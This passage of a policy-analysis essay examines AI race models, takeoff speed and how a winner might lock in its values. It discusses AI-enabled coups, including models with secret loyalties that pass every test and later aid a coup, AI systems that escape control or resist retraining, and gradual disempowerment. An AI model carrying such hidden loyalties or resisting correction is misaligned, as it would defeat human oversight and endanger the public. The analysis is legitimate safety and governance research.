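One company that slows down alone reduces the risk of catastrophe much less than a rule for everybody would. If it cuts its research share to the common-rule level, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. They do so because each now has a better chance of winning the prize and slightly less to gain from extra speed. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, a drop 27% as large as the one all three could achieve by making the same cut. If all three merely promised to make it, each would gain by breaking its promise.

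Requiring more safety research also reduces the risk much less if companies' speed is not limited. If every company has to raise its safety share from 5% to 25%, each month becomes less dangerous, but the companies put the other 75% into capability research. The chance of catastrophe falls only to 54%, compared with 4% if a common rule also limited their speed. Gan therefore expects that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety audits, will not slow the race.

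Publishing every capability finding immediately would slow the companies to the pace they would keep under a common rule, because none of them could get ahead. But companies that release their work openly usually delay it and keep some of it secret, and whatever they publish also helps rivals abroad.

### How far to trust the numbers

The 18 months and the 75% chance of catastrophe are inputs to Gan's model. Gan took both from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which offered them "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about takeoff speed and alignment difficulty. Gan then chose κ so that racing companies would spend exactly half of their computing power on capability research. The model estimates how much slower and safer the same companies would be under a common rule if full speed were that dangerous. Because it assumes the danger, it is not evidence that racing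 leads to a 75% chance of catastrophe.

The estimate of how productive safety research is comes from the same worked example. The AI Futures Project judged that a system of outside risk assessments could cut the chance of takeover from 75% to about 40%. Gan assumes that a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff would have the same effect, and calculates from this how much protection a month of research must give, which nobody has measured. If safety research gave no protection, a month's delay would only add exposure, and even a common rule would not slow the companies down.

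Racing remains much riskier than following a common rule even if safety research is far more or less productive than assumed. If it is twice as productive, racing companies speed up so much that they still face a 44% chance of catastrophe, against 3.5% under a common rule. If it is a quarter less productive, the chances are 89% and 7%.

A lower starting danger matters more. When the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, a common rule reduces it to 3.8%, so the gain shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. Racing companies then need a V of 1.7% to wait. That is about seven times what they need under a common rule, compared with 33 times in the main scenario.

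The prize for speed also accounts for less of the gap in the less dangerous scenario. In the main scenario, removing the prize closes 91% of the gap if companies still ignore the harm they do to each other, but only 39% if they already take full account of the harm from their own research. The average of the two is 65%, compared with 44% in the less dangerous scenario. So in a less dangerous world, making companies pay for the risks they impose on others would matter more relative to weakening the prize.

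Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the risk are much lower still, at 5% to 10%. If the risk at full speed is 5%, V is only 0.31%, barely above the 0.25% that companies need under a common rule. By a rough calculation from Gan's figures, the companies would then jointly choose a takeoff of about 22 months, four months longer than at full speed. This counts only the companies' own losses, and a government that also counted everyone else's would want a slower takeoff.

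### Whether a faster takeoff is itself more dangerous

All these results are about the speed that companies choose. Takeoff could also be fast because the technology makes it easy, for example if AI systems quickly become good at choosing experiments. Gan compares full-speed takeoffs of 18 and 36 months, but assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe in both. That assumption makes the average month in the shorter takeoff twice as dangerous (7.7% against 3.9%), so the comparison cannot show whether a naturally faster takeoff carries more risk.

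It does show that a short takeoff can make companies race harder. The table holds κ constant. "Full-speed takeoff" means the time takeoff takes when companies spend half their computing power on capability research.

| Full-speed takeoff | Research share when racing | Takeoff when racing | Catastrophe when racing | Catastrophe under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 95% | 7 months | 77% | 9.8% |
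| 12 months | 95% | 9.4 months | 79% | 7.9% |
| 18 months | 50% | 18 months | 75% | 5.8% |
| 24 months | 37% | 26 months | 70% | 4.8% |
| 36 months | 33% | 39 months | 66% | 3.8% |

In a nine-month takeoff, an extra month adds 6.4% of exposure instead of 2.6%, because the same danger is concentrated in fewer months. Learning during that month still removes about 11%. Waiting therefore helps less, and companies have less reason to do it.

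The main scenario does not work for takeoffs shorter than about 13 months, because Gan cannot find a value of κ for which three companies would settle on a 50% research share. In the nine-month case, a company whose rivals chose 50% would do better either by almost stopping or by going at full speed. This is a serious limitation, because the AI Futures Project's median forecasts for this stretch of takeoff range from 9 to 18 months.

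The usual argument that a fast takeoff is more dangerous in itself starts with how little time it leaves to respond to warnings. Grace, Young and Hart (2024), in *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed*, quote the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who worries that very little time might pass between the first serious warning signs and highly capable AI agents. If an AI tries to escape control in March and one that could succeed arrives in May, researchers and governments have two months to understand what went wrong and act on it.

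A fast takeoff also leaves less time to get help from AI that is capable enough to do useful safety research but still weak enough for people to control. The AI Futures Project considers time late in takeoff the most valuable for this reason. If that stage lasts a year, people can use such systems to study their successors and check the results, but in two weeks even a million copies cannot finish an experiment that takes a month to run.

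Checking research could also become a bottleneck. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* points to the volume of research people would have to supervise, and to evidence that automated research is likely to speed up capabilities much more than alignment. In Gan's terms, F would rise much faster than S, and the world would reach dangerous AI with less protection.

AI might speed up safety research as much as it does capability gains. A takeoff twice as fast would then produce the same safety knowledge in half the time. Gan's model rules this out by assuming that safety knowledge grows at a steady monthly rate, however fast capability rises. How far AI can speed up safety research is probably the most important unknown in this argument. Work that needs people's judgement or months of observation seems the least likely to keep up.

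The counterargument is that a fast takeoff means fewer months of exposure. Its strength depends on which kind of hazard dominates. Suppose capability rises steadily, the danger is the same at every level of capability, and safety knowledge grows as fast as in Gan's main scenario. If all the danger comes from steps to stronger AI, with a cumulative hazard of 2 in the absence of safety knowledge, the chance of catastrophe is 75% in a nine-month takeoff and 46% in a 36-month one. If it all comes from having AI in use, at 10% a month before any safety knowledge, the chance is 47% in nine months and 67% in 36.

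The exposure argument also holds only if the danger ends when takeoff does. Gan includes no risk after that point, reasoning that an AI still under control by then can help align its successors. If AI stays dangerous afterwards, a fast takeoff only means that people face the most powerful systems sooner and with less preparation. For this reason, and because some safety work probably cannot go faster, it is more likely than not that a naturally fast takeoff is more dangerous than a slow one.

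Deliberate delay can cause a fast takeoff later. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* warns that a ban on large training runs could leave developers with a lot of unused computing power, which they could put to work all at once when the ban ended. The AI Futures Project has the same worry about the collapse of an international agreement. A delay is much safer if people use it for safety research and end it gradually.

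### Whether shared danger makes rivals slow down

In January 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said they would favour slowing down if all their competitors did too. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when such companies would slow down without a government making them. In their model, two firms each choose a speed of development between 0 and 1, while safety research advances at a fixed speed g between those limits. Both firms risk a catastrophe that would end all their profits, but only once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research. A firm's capability raises its own profits at a rate α and lowers its rival's at a smaller rate β.

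A firm that paces itself advances at speed g, level with safety research, while a racing firm gains an extra 1 − g of capability per unit of time. If both race, their profits therefore grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). When the hazard is smaller than this, both firms are better off racing than pacing, and pacing cannot last.

If only one firm pulls ahead, its profits grow faster by (1 − g)α. When the hazard is greater than this, a leader does better by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, so permanent racing cannot last, though pacing can. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, pacing cannot last below a hazard of 0.5, and permanent racing cannot last above 1. Between those values, each firm does what it expects its rival to do. Both would prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about alone.

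Secrecy makes cooperation harder. If new capabilities stay hidden for some time before release, a firm can race in secret and build a lasting lead before its rival notices. At intermediate hazards, firms can sustain pacing only if this delay is short enough, while at high hazards they can sustain it whatever the delay. But under the looser definition of equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh use for this case, racing is always a possible equilibrium too when capabilities are hidden, however great the danger. They suggest that outside evaluators working within the companies could help by tracking progress on unreleased models.

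In the 2013 model, by contrast, knowing more about rivals usually makes things worse. Its teams choose once and cannot react to each other, so they can use the information only to decide how much safety to give up. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to a rival's restraint by holding back too, as players in the online experiment seemed to do. Revealing a company's capabilities to its rivals could therefore be dangerous just before a final sprint but helpful during a long race.

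Firms also have to trust each other. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, consider a case where the danger comes only from developing AI, so it ends once both firms stop for good. If each firm immediately sees what the other does, both stop in time to avoid certain disaster. They might never stop if each learns of the other's actions too slowly, or if each thinks its rival is too likely to be a fanatic who will carry on regardless. When trust is moderate, better monitoring can backfire, because each firm may wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself.

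Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, is much more pessimistic, concluding that no shared catastrophe is bad enough to deter a racer. Two countries each decide whether to be the first to deploy an AI that is worth V to the winner (here V is money, not the value of a month). Deploying it costs I. The AI is safe with probability π, and if it is unsafe, both countries lose D. When the winner takes everything, the two countries can expect:

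leader = πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower = −(1 − π)D

A country deploys as soon as leading is better than following. The catastrophe term is the same in both cases, so it cancels out, and the country deploys once V is greater than I/π.

Suppose I = 1, π = 0.5 and D = 10. Each country would deploy once V exceeded 2, but the leader would expect a net loss from deploying unless V exceeded 12. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region". If the catastrophe were ten times worse (D = 100), the upper threshold would rise to 102 and the lower one would stay at 2. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn also find that firms can race even when reaching AGI has negative expected value, but only once the market passes a critical size.

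Tan's result assumes that a country cannot change the chance of catastrophe by waiting. Yet in Tan's own model, more time for safety research makes the AI safer. Suppose waiting raises the chance of a safe AI from 50% to 55%, perhaps because the country's rival is not quite ready to deploy. The catastrophe then no longer cancels out when the country compares deploying with waiting. With D = 100, the country would deploy only if V exceeded 12, rather than 2, so even a small gain in safety restores much of the deterrent.

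Beliefs about whose AI is safer can also raise the risk. The worse a catastrophe would be, the more reason a country has to hurry if it thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's. Tan argues that the leaders of several AI companies have justified racing this way.

The models produce different results mostly because they differ in how much of the danger a developer can remove alone. In Tan's model a developer can remove none of it, and in Gan's one of three equal companies can remove a third. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* only the most advanced AI is dangerous, so the leader can remove all of the danger while its rival stays behind. The more danger a developer can remove by waiting, the more the prospect of a worse catastrophe will deter it from racing.

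A company that is a year ahead is roughly in the position of Fudenberg and Koh's leader until the others catch up. Three evenly matched companies are closer to Gan's case. If each believes that a rival would release the same dangerous AI within days, they are close to Tan's case. If its model were stolen, a company could move overnight from the safest of these positions to the most dangerous.

Tan also predicts that a smaller AI disaster would not stop the race, because the prize for winning would be as large as before. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster could shift firms from racing to pacing if it convinced them that the hazard was higher than they had thought. They would need to shift before safety research fell too far behind, and a fast takeoff would give them less time.

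## How a fast winner could fix its values early

Suppose the race ends without a catastrophe and the winner's AI does what the winner wants. The future could still go badly if the winner makes hurried choices that nobody can undo later. The argument that a fast takeoff and a race make this likely has four premises:

1. A fast takeoff turns a small lead into dominance by one state, company or faction.
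2. Under threat from rivals, the winner fixes its aims early.
3. Values fixed in haste are worse than those that open debate would have reached.
4. The values last.

The argument depends on all four steps being true. If each had a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be 24%. The 70% is invented, but the example shows how someone can find every step plausible and still doubt the conclusion.

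### From a small lead to dominance

Nuclear deterrence and the theft of AI models make it hard for one country to dominate the others, but they do little to stop a small group from dominating its own country. That is hard mainly because seizing power takes the cooperation of many people. Soldiers have to follow orders, and officials have to keep the state running. In December 2024, South Korea's president declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Lawmakers got in anyway and voted to end martial law within three hours, partly because many soldiers held back.

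*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways AI could remove this obstacle. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey no one else. The leaders of an AI company could build secret loyalties into its models, so that military robots pass every test and later take part in a coup. Or a few insiders could have sole access to AI that is far better than people at weapons design, planning, persuasion and hacking, and use it to gain power until they can stage a coup.

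Takeoff speed matters most for sole use, because the faster AI improves, the further a company gets ahead of its own government by keeping a new model to itself for a few months. Speed also makes secret loyalties easier to hide, because automated research leaves fewer people who might notice them, and a model with a secret loyalty could pass it on to the models it helps build. Replacing an army depends more on how many robots the government has than on how quickly AI improves. A country that automates its army over 20 years could still end up with forces that obey one person, but it would have much longer to write rules against this.

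Speed weakens the usual checks on power too. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by MacAskill and Moorhouse, imagines the events of 1925 to 2025 happening in ten years. In that scenario, the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, thought that having to decide within 24 hours would have led to a much riskier course. At ten times the normal pace, a four-year presidential term would cover 40 years of new technology, and a court that takes two years to reach a verdict would be ruling on technology that was effectively 20 years old.

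Power could also concentrate without anyone breaking the law. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) explores the tail risk that artificial general intelligence (AGI) radically concentrates the global economy and breaks democratic institutions. If AI does most of the work, most income goes to those who own capital and land. Ordinary people could no longer pressure their government by striking, and the government would depend less on their taxes. Forethought adds that an early leader could buy up scarce minerals, claim the best sites for power generation and shape regulation in its own favor.

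Davidson and his co-authors propose auditing models for secret loyalties, giving several parties access to the best models and buying AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. If a legislature, the courts and rival companies all had AI as good as the would-be ruler's, a coup would be much harder. So a fast takeoff produces dominance only if access to the best AI stays narrow. But a race gives the leader a reason to keep access narrow, because every extra party with access might leak the model to a rival.

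MacAskill expects one country or alliance to become far more powerful than all the others, even if no small group takes over. This seems more likely than rule by one person, and less worrying. An alliance of democracies would still have elections, courts and people who disagree with each other, unless somebody used AI to get rid of them.

### Why the winner might not wait

Takeoff would give whoever is in charge good reasons to tighten control. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill mentions widely available bioweapons and highly persuasive new ideologies. Mass surveillance would help the authorities find dissidents as well as people making bioweapons. A leader with a rival a few months behind would also have reason to hurry, since its advantage might be gone before a careful debate about the future was over. The leader might therefore shut down other AI projects, put its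 own AI in control of the police and postpone elections, while sincerely describing all of this as temporary.

Such measures could become permanent through what MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose the leaders of a world government can make it very likely that they stay in power for ten years. They use those ten years to make it very likely that they stay for another 20, and those 20 to secure another 40. In each period they need only enough security to prepare for the next, not the ability to rule forever.

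Longer periods are not enough by themselves. Suppose the leaders have a 10% chance of losing power in each period, however long it is. They then have a 48% chance of keeping power through seven periods, which total 1,270 years, but they will eventually lose it. If the risk instead halves each period, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, they have about an 81% chance of never losing power. Escape velocity therefore requires leaders who keep getting better at removing threats to their power. No past regime could do that, but leaders with rapidly improving AI might.

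Leaders might also entrench more over time, at first securing only their own position and later fixing particular laws. Even well-intentioned leaders might do this. One who believes in democracy, for example, might think it reckless to leave future fascists a chance of taking over. Leaders have often tried to entrench their values in the past. Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, began in 1209 and killed about 200,000 of them, and by 1350 the sect had disappeared from Europe. The Church still lost much of Europe to the Reformation two centuries later.

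AI companies could fix values in a less dramatic way. MacAskill told the 80,000 Hours podcast that society is handing more and more decisions to AI systems with a lot of discretion. A few people inside a few companies decide how the systems will use that discretion. Suppose one of these companies has six weeks before a rival's release, and its staff have to decide how much weight a new model should give to the interests of other AIs. They write down a rough answer and plan to come back to it.

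The model then helps to build its successor. It writes training examples, grades the successor's outputs and reports anything that looks wrong. Because it relies on the rough answer for all of this, the successor learns the rough answer too. After several generations, thousands of other choices depend on that answer, and few people remember that it was provisional.

This would not yet lock in the values, because the company could still retrain its models. They would be locked in if AI systems controlled enforcement and resisted retraining, or if people no longer understood the training well enough to correct it. A company in a hurry might also make mistakes in copying and pass on values it never intended. If AIs with those values took control, that would be a catastrophe.

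Companies could avoid choosing their AI's values by building AI that just follows instructions. That would leave more questions open, but it would also give whoever issues the instructions the kind of workforce a coup requires. AI that refuses to help with a coup is safer, but someone has to decide in advance what counts as a coup.

Rivals therefore give a winner strong reasons to secure its power quickly, but weaker reasons to decide what it ultimately wants to use that power for. A government could control every army on Earth and still have no firm view about whether to fill other solar systems with people. Whether the winner also fixes its values early depends a lot on the character of the AI systems it had to build on the way to winning.

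### What haste could cost

In 1925, European empires ruled much of Africa and Asia, and women in France could not vote. If one power had permanently fixed its values then, decolonisation, most of modern feminism and the animal rights movement would have come too late to change them. Anyone who regards those changes as improvements should expect that people would find mistakes in today's values too after another century of argument.

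Some of the questions are also very new. In another interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill said that although he is a moral philosopher, he had "no clue" what a good society of humans and trillions of AI beings would look like. A winner who had to answer within months would be guessing. A dictator might never find out that the guess was wrong, because moral progress often depends on having to defend one's views against opponents, and a dictator can avoid them.

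The economist Robin Hanson doubts that debate matters this much. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), his review of MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, he writes that expert deliberation has probably not been a large force in changing values so far. If he is right, a shortage of time for debate does less harm than it seems to. But people also change their values after living with the results, and a quick decision deprives them of that experience too.

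Concentrated power would also prevent trade between people with different moral views. Suppose one group wants the universe to contain as many happy digital people as possible, and another mostly wants to keep the Earth natural. If they share power, the first group can take distant solar systems and the second can have the Earth, so both get nearly everything they want. If one group rules alone, it doesn't need to offer the other anything. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* treats partial moral agreement combined with this kind of trade as the most likely route to a mostly great future.

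Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* points out that trade can help even when everyone has the same values. A moral public good is something that many people want for moral reasons, such as less poverty in distant countries. Suppose 1,000 people have £1 each. Each values a pound spent on themselves at 1, and a pound that anybody spends on reducing poverty at 0.01. Nobody donates alone, because they would give up 1 to gain 0.01. If they all agree to donate, each gives up 1 and gains 10. A single ruler with the same tastes and the whole £1,000 has nobody to make this agreement with, so the ruler spends it all on themselves.

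The example assumes that the ruler enjoys the last pound as much as the first. Somebody who controlled a whole galaxy would probably run out of selfish uses for it, and could then satisfy even a slight wish to help others while giving up almost nothing they wanted for themselves. Sharing power also creates a danger that a ruler without rivals would not face. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* warns that groups might try to win concessions by threatening to create things that others hate. If they carried out enough of these threats, the future could be worse than nothing.

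The winner's character is also a serious worry. According to MacAskill, the power-seekers who are likely to end up as global dictators are more likely than other people to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic. He considers them more likely than an average person to do something terrible, such as torturing their enemies for entertainment. Past dictators lend this support, but they are an uncertain guide to who would win an AI race, because many of them rose through civil wars and purges. The winner of an AI race might be an elected president or a chief executive with a board to persuade, and people also gain power by seeming trustworthy.

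### The winner who has all the time in the world

The best reply to this is that a winner with no rivals has no reason to hurry. Many of history's cruellest rulers acted from greed, fear or ignorance. Leopold II of Belgium, who treated Belgians well, brutally exploited the people of the Congo because he wanted their rubber. In the Soviet Union, a regional party boss promised Khrushchev he would triple meat production, then slaughtered so many animals that production collapsed in later years.

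A ruler with loyal superintelligent AI would not need forced labour or have to fear a revolt, and could always ask the AI for the truth. Making everybody rich would cost such a ruler almost nothing. Most people wish others at least a little good, and would presumably rather spend eternity as a hero than as a villain. The ruler could think for centuries, consult AI advisers, listen to critics and eventually share power. In that case, the victory would have left open which values finally prevailed, so it would not have been a value lock-in.

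Much depends on whether the ruler starts to reflect before doing something irreversible. Suppose that each year the ruler has a 1% chance of seriously opening their values to criticism and a 1% chance of permanently ending the search for better values, perhaps by altering their own mind so that a favourite belief can never change. The chance that criticism comes first is about 50%. If criticism is four times as likely as permanently ending the search each year, that chance rises to about 80%. Comfort might keep the annual chance of criticism low. Many wealthy people today are very safe and have plenty of time to think, but they spend a lot of it on other things.

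The AI advisers could also skew the values the ruler settles on. Rulers have often preferred advisers who agree with them, and this ruler could order an AI that always agreed. Even an honest adviser has to choose which arguments to raise first, so the same ruler might end up a Confucian, a Christian or a utilitarian depending on the AI's character. The developers may have settled that character under a deadline, before the winner was secure.

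For these reasons, the reply answers the fear of endless cruelty better than the fear of a mediocre future. A secure ruler has little to gain from hurting people. But a ruler who is kind to everybody could still stop thinking about ethics after ten years and waste most of the future's potential. The reply is also more convincing for a group of several hundred people than for one person, because everyone in a group is less likely to have stopped thinking about ethics.

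### How values could last

In the past, rulers who wanted to make their values permanent died, and their successors had different values. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI would make it technically possible to preserve a detailed set of values, and to build institutions that competently pursue them, for at least millions of years.

MacAskill describes how a dominant power could fix its values with a constitution. It would train an AGI that understands the constitution and has the goal of enforcing it. It would then put the AGI in charge of the country, or build every police and military robot to obey the constitution and refer unclear cases to the AGI. It would also store copies of the AGI in several places. As the working AGIs learn and change, it would reload the original to check that they still have the same goals. MacAskill compares this to calling up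 the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

Copies protect well against accidents. If there are nine, and each independently has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted before the next check, the chance that most of them are corrupt is about one in 80 million. Copies help less when the world changes. An AGI built in 2030 might have to rule on inventions and forms of life that nobody had imagined then. Learning enough to understand them might change how it reads the constitution, but if it learns nothing, its rulings might stop making sense.

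Longer lives would help rulers who did not trust a constitution to preserve their values. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s, or training an AGI to imitate him closely, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Medicine that ended ageing would have a similar effect, though a ruler with one body would be easier to kill than one with a million copies. It would also give selfish rulers a stronger motive to keep power, because they could enjoy it for much longer.

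Rulers could also design the next generation. Most future minds will probably be AIs, and their makers will be able to choose what those AIs want. A dictatorship whose citizens were designed to sincerely support it would hardly need surveillance. Free societies could stop changing too. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science usually advances when older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them. If moral views improve in the same way, people who gave all their successors their own opinions would end that progress.

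Finally, people might learn to edit their own beliefs and desires precisely. A religious zealot could make their faith immune to evidence, and a party member could make their loyalty permanent to prove it to other members. If someone made themselves want to obey a particular teacher, and also want to keep that desire, they would probably never reverse the choice.

Unforeseen events such as new inventions, famines and invasions have also brought down regimes. MacAskill expects fewer of these after a takeoff, because AI will predict the future better, new inventions will eventually run low and a global power will have no outsiders to invade it.

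All of this assumes that developers can give an AI exactly the values they want and confirm that it has kept them, which is less likely if they rush. A winner that rushed may therefore struggle to preserve its values for a million years, unless it stays in power long enough for its AI systems to finish the research on how to do this.

### Hanson's objections to lock-in

Hanson thinks MacAskill's book mixes up two processes. In one, an immortal power with stable values takes over the world and forbids any deviation. In the other, competition gradually makes the fittest values the most common. Most of Hanson's criticism concerns the takeover.

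He points out that immortality does not bring power. Biologists until recently considered individual bacteria immortal, yet bacteria compete fiercely. This is correct, but in the argument for lock-in, a fast takeoff or a coup is supposed to produce the dominant power, and immortality only helps it stay dominant.

Hanson's doubts about stable values are more serious. Firms, cities and nations can outlive any person, yet their values often change greatly. Software can last forever in principle, but it also changes and "consistently rots". One answer is that firms change largely because new people join and competitors pressure them, and a dominant power could prevent both. Software decays largely because the systems around it change. Comparing working AGIs with a stored original is a direct attempt to deal with such changes, but nobody has tried it on a mind that has to keep learning. Hanson's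 examples are a good reason to doubt that values would stay exactly the same for a million years. They are a weaker reason to expect the full range of previously possible values to return, and lock-in only requires that the range stay much smaller.

Hanson also argues that the only scenario MacAskill offers that seems capable of locking in values is "foom", in which a single AI quickly becomes far more capable than all of humanity. Hanson considered this very unlikely in 2022. AI has since begun to speed up AI research, as METR's work at Anthropic suggests, which makes a fast takeoff easier to believe in, though a doubled pace of research is still much slower than foom. MacAskill's newer essay relies on foom less than his book did, because lock-in escape velocity lets a regime entrench itself in stages, and a country could fix its own values first and become dominant much later.

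Hanson thinks that even a power that ruled the Earth for a very long time would not rule forever, because it would meet expanding alien civilisations in about a billion years. This is a fair objection to the word "forever", but it matters less for decisions made now, since a billion years of bad government would still be worth preventing.

MacAskill's book proposes a "long reflection", in which humanity makes itself safe from disaster and then spends perhaps many centuries debating what a good society would be before doing anything irreversible. Somebody would have to stop countries and companies from racing ahead in the meantime. Hanson's most useful objection is that a central power strong enough to do this could itself freeze the world's values, probably sooner than if competition had continued.

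MacAskill's own idea of escape velocity supports him here. A body with the authority to prevent irreversible change for a century could use that time to make itself impossible to remove. The book does acknowledge a "lock-in paradox", in which people have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more complete lock-in of values. Splitting the power between several bodies, and making it expire unless they all renew it, would reduce this danger but not eliminate it. But leaving everything to competition is risky too, because competition might select values that almost nobody would have chosen.

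### Where speed and rivalry matter

Dominance over other countries depends most on a fast takeoff, because slow progress would give rivals time to catch up or join forces. Dominance within a country depends less on speed, because AI soldiers who obey one person are dangerous however long they took to build. Neither kind strictly requires a race, since a company with no competitors could still use its AI to seize power.

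A race matters most for the claim that the winner acts early. Without a nearby rival, a leader has much less reason to shut down debate or release an AI whose character nobody has thought through. It could still hurry because it fears a coup or losing an election. A fast takeoff makes any such deadline tighter, because the leader has to make more decisions each month.

Speed and rivalry can each cause harm by leaving too little time for debate. Concentrated power can prevent trade between moral views and create the danger of a cruel ruler without either one, and both harms would be just as bad if power had gathered over 50 years. The ability to make values last depends only on how capable AI eventually becomes. Slowing AI down would therefore postpone the date at which somebody could make their values permanent, and how much good that did would depend on how people used the extra years.

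## Lock-in among rivals and under an agreed slowdown

Lock-in can happen without a single winner. Rivals who keep each other in check can fix values in place, sometimes without meaning to, and so can governments that agree to slow AI down. Whether competition makes lock-in more or less likely depends on how fast takeoff is and what a competitor loses by falling behind.

### Four combinations of speed and competition

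| Takeoff and competition | Who probably decides | How early | What people could still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, intense | The leader, or two or three close rivals who strike a deal | Within months, under threat | Very little once AI systems enforce the result |
| Fast, weak | Whoever runs the leading project | Whenever they choose | Almost everything if they share power, almost nothing if they don't |
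| Slow, intense | Nobody in particular, as companies and states copy whatever works | Bit by bit over decades | A lot at first, but anyone who changes course alone falls behind |
| Slow, weak | Voters, courts, legislatures and many developers | Late, and one question at a time | Most things |

If two countries are nearly tied in a fast takeoff, neither can impose its values on the other, which is better than having one leader whom nobody can stop. But intense competition also leaves each country only weeks to decide what its AI should serve. In a slow takeoff, a single winner is less likely, and most of the danger comes from competitive pressure.

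*The future of AI* (2025), a set of scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, uses a similar grid. One axis is whether AI progress levels off or becomes rapid because AI automates research. The other is whether one dominant actor or several competing actors develop advanced AI.

Decentralisation in this sense differs from race intensity, which depends more on how much each rival fears losing than on how many rivals there are. In CFG's "Plateau" scenario, many developers have good AI, but talk of an arms race fades because policymakers stop believing that AI will give anyone a decisive military edge.

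*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a country's security as its own capability minus ψ times its rival's capability, where ψ works much like enmity in Armstrong and colleagues' model. If the rival gains 10 points while the country pauses, the country loses 1 point of security at ψ = 0.1 and 10 points at ψ = 1, even though it faces a single rival in both cases.

A decentralised world might also centralise again. In one ending of the story Plateau, a research collective removes the safeguards from a powerful model that anybody can download, and a wave of hacking follows. The US, the EU and China then hastily ban the open publication of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A real disaster would give governments an excuse to do the same.

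### Competition that nobody controls

Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence as AI takes over work that companies, governments and cultures used to need people for. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that these institutions have served people fairly well mainly because they could not run without them. About 60% of US GDP goes to labour. If AI replaces that labour, governments no longer depend on people's work and taxes, and have much less reason to respond to what people want.

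Competition pushes companies to let AI make decisions that people used to make. Suppose two shipping companies use AI to negotiate contracts. One has people approve every large contract, which takes two days, and the other lets the AI sign at once. The second company wins customers, so the first has to drop its approvals or shrink. Kulveit and colleagues expect the pressure to spread to governments and culture, because companies that profit from replacing people will use the money to influence laws and public opinion.

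Small differences in growth can decide which values prevail, favoring those that go with fast growth. Suppose two countries start with equal output, and one grows by 30% a year while the other grows by 25% because it keeps stopping to debate how to use AI. The careful country has 12% of their combined output after 50 years and 2% after 100.

If people permanently lose control to AI, the result is a catastrophe rather than lock-in. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could even end in extinction, with people unable to afford land, energy or food because AI systems outbid them. The result is lock-in if people stay in charge but competition leaves them only a narrow range of ways to run things.

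More competition among AIs would protect people only while AIs need something that people provide, according to a model in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026). Rival AIs bid against each other for it and people's share rises, much as wages rise when employers compete for workers. Once AIs no longer need it, people get nothing for it, however many AIs there are. Even AIs that care about people might give them too little, because each would rather leave the giving to others.

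Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in such scenarios society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. The scenarios include plenty of feedback that makes matters worse but no restraining feedback, such as political movements or people's resistance to pressure. Jedlička thinks the expectation of superintelligence alone could cause a sudden social upheaval.

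This makes a smooth decline hard to believe. It is a weaker reply to the two-country example, because a backlash in one country does not stop the other from pulling ahead. Opposition would also have to come early, when a strike can still halt an economy.

Competition could also lock in the values of individuals. In the Alignment Forum's discussion of *AI 2040*, a July 2026 proposal for slowing AI down, one commenter worries about religious believers who tell their AI assistants to keep them faithful. Once a few do this to show their devotion, others may copy them to avoid looking less devout. Another commenter expects this to stay rare and suggests a rule against permanent commitments by people who don't understand what they are giving up.

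### Bargains that AI enforces

Rivals who cannot defeat each other may prefer a deal. Ordinary treaties last only as long as the parties want to keep them or fear the consequences of breaking them. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill argues that two countries could make a treaty last indefinitely by having an AGI enforce it, much as a single dominant power could do with a constitution. Each country would also have to check that the other's military and police AIs obeyed the treaty, which would depend on future methods for reading an AI's goals from its internal workings.

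Both sides might want such a treaty because it would spare them a war. The danger is that its terms would reflect who had leverage when they signed. Suppose two governments agree never to give AIs legal rights, because each fears that the other would create billions of loyal AI voters. Fifty years later, most people in both countries have changed their minds, but every police robot still enforces the ban. An expiry date would solve this, but whichever side the treaty favours has a reason to refuse one.

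MacAskill imagines that the world might first commit only to some minimal moral norms, which could then lead step by step to a much more complete lock-in.

A bargain still has an important advantage over rule by one winner, because at least two sets of values survive and their holders can trade. But it may do nothing for anyone left out of the negotiations.

### Borders that nobody can move

If defence becomes much easier than attack, borders could last forever even without a treaty. Conquest has often changed who rules a place and by what values. Castles and trenches favoured defenders only until attackers found ways to overcome them. MacAskill thinks advanced technology could make the defenders' advantage permanent. Each group would then keep whatever territory it held, so the first division of territory would matter enormously.

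It would matter most in space, if settled star systems are nearly impossible to capture. MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output would probably be enough to send small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond it, so settlement could begin soon after takeoff.

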